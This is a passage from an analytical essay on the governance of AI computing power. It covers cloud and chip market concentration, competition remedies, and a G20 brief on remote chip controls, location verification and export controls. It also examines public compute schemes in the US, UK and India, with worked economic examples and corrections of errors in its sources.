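Separating cloud from chip design could protect Nvidia by removing its best-funded competitors. Vipra and Myers West themselves told the FTC that cloud companies design chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. These companies can afford the development and can use the chips in their own data centres, whereas a start-up has to find its first customer. Google's chips also had outside users by 2023, including Anthropic and the image generator Midjourney.

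A supporter of separation could answer that Google can sell its chip business instead of closing it, and that the new company could supply every cloud provider, including those that would not want to depend on Google. But the new company would lose its guaranteed customer unless Google signed a long contract, which would restore part of the tie. Interoperability rules look safer, since they make it easier to switch while leaving the rival chips in production. Vipra and Myers West offered interoperability as an alternative to splitting hardware from software, but not to splitting cloud from chips.

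Separation can also raise prices. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that two successive monopolies may charge customers more than one integrated monopoly would. Suppose that customers buy 100 − P units of computing at price P, and that production costs nothing. A single company that owns both the chips and the cloud earns most by charging 50 and selling 50 units. If the businesses are separate, the chip company charges the cloud company a price w for each unit, and the cloud company then maximises its own profit by charging:

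P = (100 + w)/2

The chip company earns the most by setting w at 50. Customers then pay 75 and buy only 25 units. This leaves customers worse off and cuts the two companies' combined profit from 2,500 to 1,875.

This result requires market power at both stages. If cloud companies compete until they earn no margin, customers pay 50, the same as under integration. The example also leaves out rivals, which an integrated company could overcharge or refuse to supply. So the objection is serious where Nvidia sells to three powerful cloud companies, but weaker where many sellers compete.

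The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argued in 2021 that breaking up digital platforms is usually the wrong remedy. He preferred measures such as interoperability and changes to how the platforms are managed. He was writing about platforms in general, but his argument supports the same choice for CUDA.

### The cloud market since 2023

Amazon's lead has shrunk since Vipra and Myers West wrote their report. The table compares their 2023 figures with newer ones from the market research firm Synergy, which Haranas (2026) cites in *Cloud Market Share Q3*.

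| Share of cloud spending | First quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The 2023 column may not be strictly comparable with the others. Its shares add up to 65%, but Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives the three companies only 61% two quarters later, which suggests a change in the data rather than a sudden loss of customers. Synergy's later figures show the combined share rising to 63% in 2025 and then returning to about 61%. The three companies have therefore kept most of the market, while Google has gained on the other two. The market grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter, so Amazon's cloud sales rose by 39% even as its share fell.

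CoreWeave has become a real competitor in cloud computing. According to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, its quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion within two years. It now has 2% of the market, about a tenth of Microsoft's share.

AI labs are also moving into the cloud business. Haranas lists SpaceX, which bought the lab xAI this year, with 3% of the market and Anthropic with 2%. OpenAI is among the top twenty. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West worried about cloud companies that built models. A rule separating the two businesses would now also restrict labs that are trying to depend less on those companies. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

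Figures for AI compute alone are rarer. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). That is only slightly more than the big three's share of all cloud spending.

### What competition authorities have done

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on powerful digital platforms. Neither service meets the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), but they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*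 explains that gatekeeper status would let the Commission enforce rules on unbundling and interoperability. These rules resemble the milder proposals in the AI Now report, and the companies could keep their chips and models under them. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) also links the decision to Europe's wish to depend less on American technology.

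The Commission has been more lenient with Nvidia's acquisitions. In December 2024 it allowed Nvidia to buy Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs, because it thought customers would still have alternatives. The purchase gave the leading chip designer control of more software, the kind of integration Vipra and Myers West wanted to limit.

In July 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market. Its inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and recommended that the authority consider special duties for both, but did not order a separation. In March 2025, the authority had decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over the lab but not control. The decision shows a weakness in relying on merger law, since a cloud company can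 gain much of what it wants from a lab without buying it.

FTC staff raised a similar concern in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other firms' access to compute and engineers, but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. That same month, Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity.

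The proposal on noncompete agreements came closest to becoming US law. The FTC adopted a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025.

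## How countries should share and control computing power

Vipra and seven co-authors from Brazil, South Africa, the United Kingdom and India wrote a policy brief for the G20, a group of large economies that Brazil chaired in 2024. T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the Brazilian presidency, published it in June of that year as *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies*. The brief addresses the situation of most governments outside the United States and the European Union. Their universities and companies depend on suppliers such as Amazon and Nvidia, but they can't order these suppliers to change how they do business, as competition authorities in Washington and Brussels can.

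### The G20 brief

Vipra and her co-authors think that poorer countries risk falling far behind if they don't buy compute. But if they buy it, the project may fail or earn too little, and the money could have gone to healthcare or education. The brief puts the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about $630 million. Korinek and Vipra later used a much lower figure, but few public research budgets could cover even that.

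The United States was already ahead in computing power. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, it also had about 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025.

The brief proposes that G20 governments commit to investing together in open compute, encouraging the separation of chip software from hardware, as the AI Now report had recommended, and sharing facilities with neighbouring countries. Open compute includes open-source software for chips and open protocols for cloud services. Sharing facilities is the most direct answer to the dilemma because it divides a large fixed cost among several governments. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking already buys and runs supercomputers for 32 countries, with the European Union paying half the cost and the participating states paying the rest. Regions without a common budget would find this harder,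 since they would first have to agree on who pays, who hosts the machines and whose researchers get priority.

The second commitment is to ban on-chip control mechanisms unless countries agree to them. These mechanisms are built into a chip and let someone monitor it or switch it off remotely.

The third concerns the environment. Governments would commission a global study of AI's environmental impact, limit the energy and water that very large data centres can use, and compensate the communities and countries affected by them. An international agreement makes sense because a country that imposed limits alone might push data centres into neighbouring countries. The brief wrongly states that a single advanced AI chip can use more energy than the average American household. The 700-watt chip it refers to would use about 6,100 kilowatt-hours if it ran at full power all year, while an average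 American home uses about 10,500.

Vipra and her co-authors anticipate the objection that their agreement would slow innovation. They reply that more competition would encourage innovation, and that the industry already doubted whether larger models would keep improving. Despite these doubts, five American technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington (CNAS, 2026).

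They also consider whether cheap compute would make AI easier to misuse. They answer that a concentrated supply chain does not prevent harmful uses and makes beneficial ones more expensive. This answer is incomplete, because expensive compute makes harmful uses more expensive too. They also want a separate treaty on autonomous weapons, which would address one kind of misuse directly.

The G20 leaders' declaration of November 2024 contained no agreement of the kind the brief proposed.

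### Remote controls on chips

The brief opposes remote controls for three reasons. First, the controls would let one government watch or disable another country's AI systems, which no country would accept. Second, fear of this would push countries to build separate supply chains at great expense, and most could not manage it. Third, the controls would extend state surveillance to what individuals do with their own computers.

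Vipra had also written on her own against these mechanisms, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. The paper distinguished two reasons why governments value AI: it can give a country an economic advantage, and it has military uses. The same chips serve both purposes, so a government that can switch off chips to stop a foreign weapons programme can also switch off a foreign competitor's chips.

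The brief allows an exception for narrow, high-risk activities such as developing lethal autonomous weapons. Countries could agree to remote controls for these, and verifying each other's conduct might increase trust. The brief therefore opposes controls that one side imposes but accepts the technology in some cases. The exception would be hard to apply. A cluster that trains a weapon's targeting software may look much like one that trains a delivery drone, and the finished weapon may carry only a small chip that data-centre monitoring would not detect.

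*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the fullest case for using compute to enforce safety rules. They point out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas a large AI cluster needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can detect such a cluster and deny chips to someone who breaks the rules. Only a few companies make those chips, so a rule needs the cooperation of only a few suppliers. *Future of compute review*, a submission to a British government review, makes a similar argument and proposes tiers of oversight based on how much compute a developer uses.

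Such tiers are possible because compute is easy to measure. If a developer runs N chips, each capable of s operations a second, for t seconds and at a fraction u of their full speed, the total is:

C = N × s × u × t

Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained this way would face extra duties. A regulator can estimate the total from the size of the cluster without reading the developer's code.

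*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS, explains how chips themselves could help enforce limits on their use. A chip might need a renewable licence to run at full speed, for example, or might produce a signed record showing that its owner kept to an agreed limit. Aarne and his colleagues maintain that a good design would need neither secret monitoring nor a back door. They argue that such features would allow narrower export controls. A government that can't tell where its chips end up may block sales to a whole country, but with reliable verification it could allow sales to honest buyers there.

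Both sides agree that a few companies control the supply of chips. Sastry and his colleagues see this concentration as a way to enforce rules, while Vipra and her co-authors see it as a problem to fix. Their goals conflict, because a supply chain with many independent producers would give regulators fewer places to intervene. Supply is still concentrated. ASML has no rival, and TSMC does 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

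The disagreement is about whether the extra security is worth the power that remote controls would give to the states that control the chips. The security benefit depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large clusters. The Chinese company DeepSeek weakened that assumption when it matched leading models with much less compute, though more compute still helps a developer with the same methods. The danger of abuse depends on who can issue commands to the chip. Almost all the relevant companies are in the United States or allied countries, so in practice Washington would have most of the power. Lehdonvirta, Wú (who also co-wrote the G20 brief) and Hawkins add in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that countries hosting AI compute are likely to be better placed than other countries to impose their rules on AI systems.

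A ban on remote controls would not take this power away. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have used ordinary export licences to cap exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. A remote off switch would still be more dangerous than a licence, because it would also affect chips a country had already bought. But governments that want a secure supply would also need commitments on export controls, and the brief's proposals include none.

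### Chip tracking and export controls in 2026

The main proposal now under discussion is milder than an off switch. Location verification lets a seller or government check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the distance to the chip is at most:

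d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold there had not gone to Shanghai, but the test would not show what the chip was computing.

The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for export-controlled chips. Nvidia built optional location software for its customers later that year. In May 2026 CNAS was still urging location verification and tighter controls on the fast memory that AI chips need, to keep scarce chips from reaching unauthorised users.

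The G20 brief puts monitoring and shutdown in one category, but its reasons apply much more strongly to shutdown. A location check cannot disable another country's hospital software, though it does give a foreign government some information about where that country keeps its computers. A chip that already responds to a remote server could also receive other commands later.

China's reaction supports the brief's prediction about trust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. By autumn the regulator had barred companies from buying the H20, according to a Tech Policy Press article. But China was already building its own chips in response to the export controls, so tracking proposals can explain only part of the split.

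The United States has meanwhile loosened some of those controls. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. The policy's quick reversals give other countries a reason to want compute they control themselves.

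### Public compute

Public compute is computing power that governments fund or provide for research, public services or domestic firms. It can reduce dependence on large technology companies, but governments often have to buy it from those same companies. Vipra and Myers West raised this worry in the AI Now report. Their example was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an American plan to give researchers access to compute, data and models. The plan could pass public money to the big cloud providers.

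The pilot version of NAIRR combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies, so nearly three-quarters of its resources came from the private sector. Companies often contribute cloud credits or hardware, so in the pilot they mostly gave resources away. But a researcher who learns to work on one company's cloud may find it costly to leave when the free credits end. Demand also far exceeded supply. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* reports that the pilot received more than 150 proposals in its first round and funded 35.

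Vipra studied such schemes more closely at the Ada Lovelace Institute, in a project led by Matt Davies and supported by the Mozilla Foundation. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) presented early findings that November, and a full report followed in February 2025. They did desk research, held two roundtables, and interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts, including people working on NAIRR, EuroHPC and British supercomputers. The interviews gave them good information about how governments design the schemes, but less about the start-ups and small organisations that fail to get access. None of the interviewees named in the final report works at a Chinese institution, so its account of China probably relies more on documents and outside specialists.

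The early briefing sorts schemes by who delivers the compute, from state-owned machines to vouchers for private services. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) instead sorts them into four families, each with its own uses and risks.

| Type of scheme | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose public supercomputers | US Department of Energy laboratories | Spreading money too thinly across kinds of compute |
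| Public facilities for AI | AI Research Resource (UK) | Strengthening existing monopolies |
| Networks of smaller data centres | City-owned data centres in China | No proof that it works at national scale |
| Vouchers and subsidies | IndiaAI Mission | Subsidising dominant companies |

Davies and Vipra found no single best approach. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) reached the same conclusion. This is unsurprising, since some governments want scientific research and others want a domestic AI industry.

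They found that most researchers and start-ups need only a small cluster of GPUs, along with software and people who know how to use the cluster, although news coverage concentrates on giant machines. Governments can therefore help many users without matching the spending of the largest AI labs. Buying hardware only for AI can weaken a government's bargaining position, because few companies sell it. Leaving out AI hardware can also be a mistake. Britain built its ARCHER2 supercomputer entirely from central processing units, which suit many scientific simulations but are poor for AI research.

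Davies and Vipra's main concern is value capture, in which private companies take most of the benefit of public spending. They suggest that users of public compute might have to publish their findings and share trained models, though they could still sell products based on them. They also want independent bodies to allocate compute, and rules to separate cloud companies from AI development where necessary. Public compute therefore supplements rather than replaces the remedies in the AI Now report, since a public buyer still has to deal with Nvidia.

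They recommend ten-year funding plans because Britain had cancelled a planned exascale supercomputer (capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second) that would have cost about £900 million. In July 2025, the UK government set out a longer-term plan in its *UK Compute Roadmap*. That government left office in 2026, so the plan's continuation already depends on new leaders.

The environmental section of *Computing Commons* wrongly treats Microsoft's annual water consumption of 7.8 million cubic metres as about equal to the 7.4 cubic kilometres of water in Loch Ness. Loch Ness holds nearly a thousand times as much. The example of Ireland, where data centres used 21% of the country's electricity in 2023, is better evidence for the same concern.

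### India's subsidies as a test

The Indian government first planned to build a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs with private partners. It then switched to subsidising access to privately owned chips, with a budget of 4,568 crore rupees over five years. Davies and Vipra give this as £417,000, evidently a mistake for £417 million. Approved users choose the chips they need, and the government checks that nobody resells the compute.

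By late 2025, the government said the scheme offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour. Many of the suppliers are Indian cloud companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks, so much of the money goes first to them instead of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This avoids part of AI Now's worry, but some of the money still reaches Nvidia, the dominant supplier, because these companies mostly buy its chips. Davies and Vipra also observed that the rules for joining the scheme favoured large, established providers.

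How much a subsidy helps users depends on how easily suppliers can offer more compute. In a competitive market, and for a small subsidy, the users' share is approximately:

users' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Elasticity measures how strongly the quantity demanded or supplied responds to a change in price. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 1, but chips are so scarce that supply has an elasticity of only 0.25. Users then keep a fifth of the subsidy. If the government pays 40 rupees per GPU-hour, users pay 8 rupees less and suppliers receive 32 rupees more. India buys a small share of the world's chips, so its subsidy probably has little effect on Nvidia's prices. Indian providers are more likely to capture the subsidy's value, if too few of them compete.

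Davies and Vipra conclude that subsidies alone cannot create AI sovereignty, because the country still depends on foreign chips. *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?* describes the Indian government as having a different aim, which is to decide who gets compute and on what terms, whoever made the chips. The scheme gives the government that power over the compute it subsidises, but no protection if the United States stops selling the chips.

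The scheme is also small compared with private spending. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI is a Nvidia sales channel using development language* puts the whole IndiaAI Mission at $1.25 billion and the projected 2026 capital spending of the four largest American cloud companies at $690 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend the equivalent of India's entire multi-year budget in about 16 hours. India can't outspend them, but the finding that most users need only a few GPUs suggests a more achievable goal. Officials at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 said the country should now concentrate on results in health, education and agriculture instead of merely adding data-centre capacity (Lokmat Times, 2026). They also stressed skills and shared infrastructure, which Davies and Vipra had recommended a year earlier.

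### Semiconductors and recent writing

Little of Vipra's doctoral research on semiconductor supply chains is public. Her Bot Populi biography lists labour, digital industrialisation and technological sovereignty among her interests, and her recent articles connect these subjects to India's attempt to build a chip industry. In *Why India's semiconductor dreams rest on rethinking labour policy*, published by Scroll in October 2025, she treats the conditions of chip workers as part of industrial policy, as its title indicates. Her earlier work on compute focused mostly on companies and governments rather than workers.

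She also wrote the article on India for a series about AI sovereignty in the BRICS countries, which CyberBRICS announced in the *African Journal of Information and Communication*.
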